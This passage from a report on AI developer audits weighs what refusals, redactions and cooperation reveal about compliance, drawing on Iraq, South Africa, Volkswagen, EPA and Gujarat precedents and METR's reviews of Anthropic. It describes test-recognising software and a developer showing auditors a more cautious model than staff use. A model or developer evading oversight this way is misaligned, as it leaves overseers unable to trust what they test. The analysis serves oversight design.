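Delays are harder to classify. Auditors can compare a delay with the time the developer takes to get the same data for its own use. If engineers can pull access records within an hour during an outage, a three-week wait needs explaining, although lawyers may reasonably want a few days. Nuclear inspectors avoid many of these arguments because their deadlines are set in advance. Under the Additional Protocol, states generally get 24 hours' notice of a complementary access visit, and inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another place there at two hours' notice or less. An audit agreement could allow two days for logs and ten for documents that lawyers must read first.

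Sometimes the developer agrees to the request and then reports that the records no longer exist. American federal courts handle this problem under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. When a party should have kept electronic records but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can replace them, a judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party. The judge must first find that the party was not just careless but meant to deprive its opponent of the records.

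An auditor doesn't need a court's level of proof to revise an estimate, but should still ask, as a court would, whether the audit prompted the loss of evidence. The loss of logs is weak evidence of a violation if a 90-day deletion rule removed them before anyone announced an audit, but strong evidence if they disappeared the day after the auditor asked for them.

### Why a compliant developer might refuse

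| Reason given | How to test it | What the developer could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Ask which outsiders have seen the material, and on what terms | Answers to the compliance question, without the research method |
| Test reports contain dangerous instructions | Ask who inside the company can read them | Dates, scores and approvals, with the model's answers removed |
| Access would create a security risk | Ask the security team to describe the risk | Staff run the auditor's search while the auditor watches |
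| Legal privilege | Ask for a list of the withheld messages, with dates, authors and recipients | The underlying facts, from logs or staff |
| Privacy | Ask which law applies, and to which fields in the records | Codes in place of names |
| A contract with another company | Read the clause, then ask the other company | A limited waiver |

Claims of legal privilege need particular care because privilege can be a strong reason to withhold a document but is easy to stretch. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court explained that privilege protects what a client tells its lawyer, but not the underlying facts. A developer can therefore withhold its lawyer's memo about a late test, but it can't claim privilege over the test date just because the memo mentions it. But a company that voluntarily shows the memo to an outside auditor may lose the right to withhold it from an opponent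 in court. A developer facing a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI would therefore have good reason to refuse, even if the memo showed it had done nothing wrong.

Violators can give all these reasons too, and will presumably choose whichever sounds most respectable, so a reason's general plausibility should carry little weight. Whether the developer accepts an alternative that addresses the reason is better evidence.

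### Breaking the duty to cooperate

When a developer refuses a request, the auditor should assess separately whether it broke a duty to cooperate and whether it broke its safety promise. The request, the audit agreement and the reply may be enough to answer the first question. The second depends on who used the coding model in June. In a voluntary assessment, the developer may have no duty to cooperate, but its refusal can still be evidence about whether it kept its safety promise.

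As Baker and colleagues note, a treaty could define a party's refusal of an inspection as a procedural violation in its own right. It would then not need to presume an underlying violation.

In its dispute with North Korea, the IAEA distinguished between refusing an inspection and diverting nuclear material. In February 1993, the agency asked to inspect two sites at Yongbyon that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste, and North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. On 1 April, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board also said that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, but it did not say that North Korea had diverted any.

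In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had to respond to an inadequate answer from an AI developer. On 28 January it announced that it had asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis. It also asked whether they stored the data in China and how they had informed people whose data they had scraped from the web. It gave the companies 20 days to reply.

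The companies replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. According to its announcement of 30 January, the Garante considered this reply completely insufficient and contrary to its own findings. It ordered the companies to immediately limit their processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

A company that believed it was outside the Garante's jurisdiction might have sent much the same reply, so the reply was weak evidence about how DeepSeek handled data. But it answered none of the questions about Italian users, and the Garante had evidence that the service was reaching them. The urgent order protected those users before the investigation established what the companies had done. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a model while its developer withholds safety test results, without deciding whether the tests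 took place.

### Should a refusal create a presumption of guilt?

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as adulterated if the owner of the factory that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. Congress introduced this rule for drugs in 2012 and extended it to medical devices in 2017. The Act also bars imports of food from a foreign facility that refuses entry to American inspectors. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the product. Its guidance allows for reasonable explanations, such as keeping an inspector out of a sterile area until they have put on the required clothing.

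The practical reason for such a rule is that, without it, a violator will refuse access if it expects a small penalty for refusing and a large one for what an inspection would reveal. The company also holds the evidence, so it can usually prove compliance more easily than a regulator can prove a violation.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. Buyers assume the worst about anything withheld, so the seller does better to reveal everything. The same reasoning would apply to an audit if developers could prove their test dates without expense or other burden. Those with the best records would do so, which would make the rest look worse, and the best of the rest would then want to come forward too. Eventually only those with the worst records would stay silent, and the auditor could safely treat silence as an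 admission.

The argument fails when disclosure itself harms the company, for instance by helping its competitors. In Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), managers facing such harm withhold moderately good news as well as bad, so outsiders can't tell which they are missing. Most of the reasons in the table above involve harm of this kind.

For a state, disclosure can lead to defeat in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains the rarity of arms control agreements by a trade-off between transparency and security. A deal needs enough monitoring to show that each side is keeping it, but the same monitoring may show a rival where a state is weak or how to attack it. If the least intrusive monitoring that would reveal cheating is too dangerous to accept, there is no workable deal, even when both states would honour it. A government may therefore refuse inspectors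 because it fears what they will learn about its defences, even if it has no illegal weapons to hide.

The trade-off between disclosure and security is usually easier to manage for an AI company, because its auditor is not normally a rival and a contract can bar the auditor from working for one. But under a treaty between rival governments, the inspectors might report to the state that the developer needs to protect its models from, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of non-compliance.

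A presumption can also distort the auditor's behaviour. If every refusal produces a finding, an auditor under pressure to find something could ask for more than any sensible company would give. Never presuming anything would be the wrong solution, because it would reward companies for refusing access.

 

A narrower presumption, open to rebuttal, seems defensible where the developer knew of the duty beforehand, the request was specific, and the developer turned down an alternative that met its stated concern. The presumption is a rule about who bears the consequences of missing evidence, so the auditor should still report an honest estimate of whether the violation occurred.

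### Iraq's obstruction and what it hid

Iraq shows how a reasonable inference from obstruction can become disastrous. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It created an inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check that Iraq complied, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

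Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September, Iraq held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they had found documents on the nuclear weapons programme and wouldn't give them back. That summer, Iraq had also secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden and kept few records, so it could not later prove that it had moved closer to compliance.

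Treating obstruction as a sign of guilt worked well in those years. Until July 1995, Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm.

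The later disputes are harder to interpret. Iraq resisted inspections of presidential and security sites, claiming that the inspectors were spying. The claim was partly true. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example of their trade-off, since inspections that could find hidden weapons could also help an enemy find Saddam. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return.

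Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with a new body, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. On 27 January 2003, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq was on the whole cooperating well on process. He said it had opened every site the inspectors wanted to see, all but one of them promptly. But it was not yet cooperating on substance, by which he meant volunteering the evidence that would settle the open questions.

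Blix cited an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared 19,500, which left 6,500 bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unexplained. An UNSCOM inspector had found the document in 1998, but Iraqi officials had taken it from her. Blix also reported that UNMOVIC had asked to interview 11 people in Baghdad and that none would speak without an Iraqi official present.

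The American and British governments inferred that Iraq still had the missing weapons. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council on 5 February that Iraq was concealing them, and some governments that opposed an invasion shared the suspicion. Blix, however, warned the Council on 14 February not to assume that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he did not rule it out. On 7 March he said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, and the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began on 20 March.

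The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions and no credible sign that production had resumed. It judged that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no stocks of biological weapons. Saddam had wanted to be able to restart some of this work once sanctions ended. Iraq had also built missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which UNMOVIC had discovered and begun destroying before the war. Iraq had broken its duty to cooperate and one of the weapons rules, but it did not have the stockpiles that its behaviour suggested.

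One mistake governments made was to consider only how likely an armed Iraq was to obstruct inspectors. A disarmed Iraq, afraid of invasion and embarrassed by its earlier lies, was also likely to obstruct them. If the probabilities were 95 per cent for an armed Iraq and 80 per cent for a disarmed one, obstruction was weak evidence of weapons, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Governments also tended to discount the access that Iraq gave in 2003 and the several hundred inspections that found no stockpile.

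#### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, used captured Iraqi records to explain why Iraq did not fully disclose its weapons programs. Disclosure may earn a state that has cheated some relief, but it may also bring punishment and make the state's enemies wonder what else it is hiding. Iraq's admissions in 1995 exposed four years of false declarations, which gave inspectors good reason to trust its next declaration less. Relief was also doubtful. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

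Braut-Hegghammer also found that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own officials. People who had spent years hiding things under orders were slow to believe that the orders had changed, and feared punishment for saying too much. Scientists later told American investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to tell anyone where. Their silence would have looked to outsiders like a government's attempt to protect a stockpile.

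By 2003, even full cooperation might not have been enough. Iraq dug up fragments of bombs it had destroyed and proposed testing the soil where it said it had poured away anthrax. Blix told the Council that the results would still be open to interpretation. A soil test could not show exactly how many litres had been poured there 12 years earlier.

An AI developer can get into a similar position on a small scale. Suppose a team deletes an untested model and its logs in a panic, and management later wants to prove that only eight people used it. The logs would also be missing if 60 people had used it. An auditor will learn nothing from failing to get proof that no longer exists, and should look for billing records, backups and witnesses instead. Employees may also need a credible promise that admitting an earlier concealment won't be worse for them than continuing it.

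The comparison with Iraq is limited because few developers have its record of deception and none faces invasion. Computer systems also tend to leave more copies of a record than a pit in the desert does, so a technology company is less convincing when it says "we can't prove it".

### Redacted evidence in METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for in 2026, and much of the withholding happened later, when METR's reviews were published. Readers of the reviews therefore need to know what the evaluators could not see and what they saw but could not publish.

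The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues contained no redactions, but it relied partly on non-public evidence. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

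A passage redacted from a public report may still have been shown to the reviewer. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report before METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of another Anthropic risk report, from February, that included five passages missing from the public version. METR discussed redactions separately in that review and tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. A bare statement that "nothing was redacted" would not have told readers which conclusions those were.

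The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research involved far more withholding.

| Material | What METR saw | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data on training, benchmarks and staff productivity | Most of what it requested | Selected results |
| Interviews | About 15 key staff, with particularly sensitive topics excluded | General findings |
| Items that Anthropic considered too sensitive to share | Nothing, in a small number of cases | A statement that such cases existed |
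| METR's own full report of about 100 pages | Everything | A version without most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. They could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. The report lists the important evidence that they could and could not discuss. It warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

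METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had little confidence in that finding because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An auditor whose opinion keeps changing as new data arrives has good reason to think that the withheld items might change it again.

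In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given similar reasons in October for letting evaluators see information that the company wouldn't publish.

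The redactions probably count only slightly against Anthropic. The explanation for them fits the material, since data on what speeds up research would be useful to a rival. The conclusions Anthropic left in were also awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Still, an outsider can't rule out that removing the evidence helped Anthropic by making those conclusions easier to dismiss.

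One disclosed passage suggests what redactions may keep from readers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it sounded more certain than the evidence justified.

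Redactions don't always affect an evaluator's conclusions. In its pilot report on four developers earlier in the year, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful only if the evaluator is free to say the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that, ten days later, Anthropic agreed to let METR publicly question redactions without revealing what they covered.

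Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks confidential review is a poor basis for safety standards at this stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. More people therefore need to see the evidence and argue about what it means. A less public option is to give the full report to someone with legal authority. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

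Cotra's objection is weaker for a narrow compliance question. Judging how fast research is accelerating may require data that a rival would want, but a developer can usually disclose when it ran a safety test and when staff first used the model without revealing how it built the test or the model. If it redacts those dates and won't show them even to the auditor, trade secrecy is a much less convincing explanation.

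## Whether cooperative organisations have turned out to be compliant

The estimates so far rest on guesses about how many violators would open their logs or accept managed access. Older inspection regimes sometimes provide better evidence by pairing a record of how an organisation treated its inspectors with a later measurement of what it had been doing. The best of this evidence comes from pollution control, because engineers can measure chimney emissions without relying on the plant manager's account.

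### American facilities that reported their own violations

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces or waives penalties for companies that discover a violation, report it promptly and correct it. To get the full reduction, a company must have found the violation through systematic self-auditing. Reporting a violation may prompt an inspector to look for other problems, so self-reporting should be harder to fake than signing a code of conduct.

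In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether companies that reported their own violations went on to behave better. They compared 688 facilities that had reported a violation with about 19,300 that hadn't. They matched each self-reporter with facilities in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. For up to five years, they counted visits by air-pollution inspectors and, for facilities required to report them, accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills from ruptured tanks.

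| Change after self-reporting, compared with matched facilities | All self-reporters | Clean recent record | At least one recent citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental toxic releases | Down 20% | Down 23% | No clear change |
| Air-pollution inspections | Down 17% | Down 23% | No clear change |

The 20 per cent fall amounted to about 0.35 fewer releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7. Releases fell by 7 per cent at facilities with a recent citation, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is less certain than the table suggests, because a gap that large would appear about 6 times in 100 even if both had responded alike.

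Inspectors reduced their scrutiny only of the facilities with clean records, although the EPA had not promised anyone fewer inspections. Its staff disagreed about what a self-reported violation implied about a facility. One inspector told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a self-reporter, while another thought that a facility with one mistake was probably making others. In the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the reduced scrutiny was warranted.

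The study can't show that self-reporting caused the improvement, because a new plant manager might have both reported the old violation and replaced the old tanks. This matters little to an auditor, who only needs to know whether self-reporting predicts good behaviour. Two other limits matter more. The study measured accidental releases, which are not the same as violations and which the companies reported themselves. It also measured a change over time, so it doesn't give the share of self-reporters that were complying with the law, which an auditor would need for a likelihood ratio.

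Companies that reported their own violations also chose which ones to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies had disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that the EPA had found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations and only 17 per cent of the others. For instance, the telecommunications company GTE disclosed 511 violations when it admitted that it had not notified the authorities of batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The EPA's proposed fines, before any discount, also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

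Some of this difference arises because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. Missing paperwork may also be easier for a company to find than a leak. Even so, an auditor who hears that a developer has reported 40 of its own lapses should ask how many concerned safety tests rather than late forms.

### Auditors paid by the plants they check

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The audited company picks and pays the auditor, as under the Illinois AI law. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

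About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the ordinary system. At the others, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was nearly double the going rate, which was often too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits, or backchecks, to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, higher pay went to the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

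Late that year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where auditors had no reason to expect this. The table covers eight air and water pollutants, and its last row is calculated from the other two rows.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
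| Smallest share of auditors' "within the limit" readings that backchecks would contradict | 34% | 8% |

The results for dust from boiler chimneys were worse. Auditors under the ordinary system reported 93 per cent of plants within the limit, but backchecks found 59 per cent over it. Even if every plant the auditors reported as over the limit really was, a favourable report would lower the estimated chance of a violation only from 59 to 56 per cent. These plants had hired an auditor and filed the paperwork, so they were formally cooperating.

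Staged compliance probably explains only a small part of the gap between auditors' readings and backchecks under the ordinary system. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have switched on their filters or run the boiler more gently for the day. But plants in the reformed system had the same notice, and there the auditors' readings nearly matched the backchecks. Invented readings seem to explain most of the gap. Auditors reported dust levels between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself at 73 per cent of plants, while backchecks found only 19 per cent in that range.

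Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the plant wasn't paying them. Pollution also fell at plants in the reformed system, almost entirely at the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

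### Random and targeted inspections

Duflo and her colleagues ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. They doubled the inspection rate at a random set of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits produced many more citations, but the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

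When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected of polluting heavily. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random inspections achieved little.

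The regulator managed this with poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would cut emissions further. Its inspectors could still draw on earlier readings and visits, which an auditor on a first visit to an AI developer would lack. The experiment didn't test whether a plant's cooperation was a good guide to which plants to inspect.

Random inspections show how often unsuspected plants break the rules, which the threefold figure doesn't measure. A regulator that visits only the plants it suspects can't tell whether its suspicions are accurate. An auditor could test its own suspicions by inspecting a few sites at random, even if most of the violations turn up at the sites chosen for a reason.

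### South Africa's nuclear records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. When inspectors came to check the inventory, South Africa didn't tell them that some of its highly enriched uranium had come from bombs. Its agreement with the agency required a complete inventory but didn't require it to disclose what the material had been used for. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme to parliament in March 1993 and opened its sites and records to the agency.

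The inspectors mainly needed to know whether South Africa had kept some uranium back. Enriching uranium consumes a known amount of raw material and leaves a large quantity of depleted uranium behind, so they could use the enrichment plant's daily operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made, and compare that estimate with the declared stock. After working through some apparent discrepancies, the agency concluded later in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and it found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. Inspectors also visited the former weapons buildings and watched South Africa disable the shafts it had drilled for a nuclear test.

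South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons design documents before the announcement, so the inspectors could not check everything. The agency did not conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use until 2010, after years of further work under the Additional Protocol.

De Klerk's invitation to inspectors was weaker evidence of compliance than it may appear. His government wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and it would have had the same reason to invite inspectors if it had hidden enough uranium for one bomb and shown them everything else. The invitation mattered mostly because it let inspectors check whether the country's uranium figures added up. Iraq had no comparable figures to offer.

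### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold nearly 500,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed, up to 35 times the limit in one case.

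Volkswagen looked cooperative for more than a year afterwards. Its staff met California's regulator and the EPA, supplied data and offered technical explanations. In December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, it accepted that employees had decided to appear cooperative while concealing the test-recognition software. The recall update also made that software better at telling a test from ordinary driving.

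California's regulator retested recalled cars in 2015 and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen's further explanations didn't account for the results, and regulators would not certify its 2016 diesel models for sale without a satisfactory answer. In August an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception in early September.

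Every meeting and data file in that period had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an honest manufacturer with a faulty part would have held the same meetings and run the same recall. The retest was more informative, because recalled cars would be much cleaner on the road if Volkswagen's explanation was true, but might not be if the company was concealing something. An auditor can test a developer's explanations in the same way. If the developer attributes the early use of the coding model to automated accounts, the auditor should work out what else would then be true, such as requests arriving at regular intervals through the night, and check for it.

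Volkswagen also built staged compliance into its cars. The company knew the details of the regulators' test, so it could design cars that passed the test but exceeded emissions limits on the road. A developer could similarly give an auditor a more cautious version of a model than the one its staff use. Comparing hashes, as described earlier, would help detect this, as would testing the model through an ordinary employee's account.

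South Africa and Volkswagen both gave inspectors data and meetings, and nobody could have distinguished them by the amount of data or the number of meetings. Inspectors in South Africa could check the records against material that would have been very hard to fake, but US regulators had no equivalent check on Volkswagen until someone measured its cars' exhaust outside the laboratory.

### Who volunteers, and what nobody finds

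Organisations that volunteer for scrutiny differ from those that don't, but they are not always more compliant. Toffel and Short note that facilities were more likely to self-report if regulators had recently given them more attention. Innes and Sam (2008) reported in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that companies joined another American scheme, the 33/50 programme for cutting toxic emissions, partly because they expected lighter scrutiny in return. Volunteers include both organisations that are confident in their records and organisations that want less attention from inspectors.

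Toffel and Short also cite a review of many voluntary environmental programmes in which participants improved no more than non-participants. The Audit Policy may have done better because it asked companies to admit violations. But only a small minority of companies chose to do so, so their record is a poor guide to what would happen if a law required every company to report.

Undetected violations are a separate problem, because the number of citations depends on how often inspectors visit. Suppose inspectors visit self-reporters 17 per cent less often, as they did in the American study, and each visit is equally likely to uncover a violation. Citations would then fall by about 17 per cent even if nobody's behaviour had changed, and an analyst who judged compliance by citations would conclude that cooperation had improved it. Accidental releases are a better measure, because companies must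 report them whether or not an inspector visits. However, a company that feels less watched may also report less carefully.

The Gujarat experiments partly avoided both problems. Around 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit report in a typical year, although the penalty could be closure. About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent engineers to measure pollution at plants whether or not they had filed, and reached 408 of the 473. The improvement from the reformed audits was smaller, and no longer statistically clear, among plants that had filed. Duflo and colleagues took this as a sign that especially dirty plants under the ordinary system were not filing reports, so a study of filed reports alone would have missed them.

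Well-known cases are an even more selective sample. Volkswagen's is famous because the deception was discovered. A company that cheated while cooperating just as smoothly, and was never caught, would be recorded as cooperative and compliant. Nobody knows how many such companies there are, so the well-known cases can show that this kind of deception is possible but not how often it happens.

### What carries over to AI developers

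Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI developers, one that compares how much access they gave with a later, independent finding about whether they had kept their commitments. The embedded assessments of 2026 come closest, but they did not check compliance with a list of promises. OpenAI's dealings with California's Attorney General may yield one case once a court has ruled. Public scorecards can't fill the gap if they rely on what AI companies publish, because a company that disclosed little would score badly even if it kept its commitments, and one that disclosed a lot might score well while breaking them.

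More time will provide only limited evidence, because there are so few leading developers. Suppose a perfectly accurate audit found no violations at any of five cooperative developers. If the true rate of violation among such developers were 45 per cent, and their behaviour were independent, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of that result. Auditors could collect more data by studying individual promises, models or sites, but one company's promises aren't independent of one another. They would also need to record each reply to a request before seeing the evidence, and to inspect some sites in depth regardless of how cooperative the developer had been.

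Until then, auditors have to rely on findings from other fields, some of which apply better than others. The effect of letting companies choose and pay their auditors is probably the safest to apply. It comes from a randomised experiment, the same firms changed their behaviour when their incentives changed, and the incentive is the same in Illinois. The size of the effect may differ, because Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator barely read, while the few organisations able to audit a frontier developer have public reputations to protect. The same pressure can still affect them, as the evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation acknowledged.

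Random assignment would be difficult because there are so few qualified auditors, and many of them have worked with the developers they would be checking. Unannounced backchecks look more practical. A regulator could hire another team to repeat a fifth of an auditor's tests and log searches, without telling the auditor which ones.

AI developers, too, are probably more willing to disclose minor violations than serious ones, since any organisation would rather admit to a filing error than to a dangerous shortcut. Developers do sometimes disclose serious matters, as Anthropic did with its testing incidents. But Anthropic looked for those incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, much as American facilities tended to come forward when regulators were already paying attention.

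South Africa's experience applies mainly to large training runs, where an auditor can reconcile computing use with declared work. A skipped biological-weapons test leaves no trace comparable to South Africa's depleted uranium. Volkswagen is the closer comparison for promises like running that test, and the auditor needs to observe something the developer did not prepare.

The finding about clean records is the hardest to apply to AI developers. The facilities Toffel and Short studied were under an established inspection regime. Inspectors visited plants and issued citations, so a few years without a citation was some evidence of compliance. AI developers have hardly been inspected. One with no recorded violations may have an excellent safety team, or may never have been inspected. Giving its cooperation extra weight because of its clean record would treat a lack of inspections as evidence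 of good conduct.

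## When to move to a more intrusive step

An auditor who can't infer much from a developer's helpful manner or clean record still has to decide how intrusive the inspection should be. If the chance of a violation is 9.7 per cent after the document review, as in the earlier example, the auditor could sign the report, ask for unannounced log access or send a team to the data centres. Inspectors in other fields make this decision under rules that set out who may order the next step and on what grounds. Those rules rarely specify how likely a violation must be, but an auditor can work out a threshold from the burden the step imposes and the harm it might prevent.

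### Thresholds in existing laws and treaties

The table compares nine thresholds. The first four come from the EU's AI Act and from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose AI models and fines their developers. The last is only a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI that far outperforms people, under a council led by the United States and China.

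| Power | Trigger | Level of proof | Who decides | Right of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91: request for information | Commission needs the information to assess compliance | No evidence of a violation | Commission | Can ask for more time; EU courts |
| AI Act, Article 92: evaluation of a model | Information was insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | No evidence of a violation | Commission's AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | Can object to the chosen experts; EU courts |
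| AI Act, Article 93: corrective measures | Non-compliance, or a systemic risk | For risk reduction, a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Commission | Can offer binding commitments; EU courts |
| Regulation 2026/1755: interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage | Prima facie finding of an infringement | Commission | EU courts |
| US administrative warrant | Evidence about one site, or a neutral inspection plan | Less than a criminal search needs | Judge | Can refuse entry until a judge issues a warrant, then contest it |
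| IAEA special inspection | State's information is inadequate | Agency's judgement that it is inadequate | IAEA, after consulting the state | Arbitration, which doesn't delay action the board calls urgent |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Another state's concern about a violation | Request must not be frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours | Can limit access, but not refuse the inspection |
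| Nuclear test inspection (treaty not in force) | Suspected nuclear explosion | No fixed level, but the request must rest on technical data | At least 30 of 51 council members must approve | Can offer the council an explanation |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Information about dangerous AI activities | "Credible" information | Council, by consensus | Must approve the inspectors |

Most of these powers don't require anyone to show that a violation is likely. The American rule comes from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a San Francisco tenant's right to refuse entry to a housing inspector who had no warrant. But the Court also made such warrants easy to get. A city could justify one by the type of building or the time since the last inspection, without any sign of a fault in that home.

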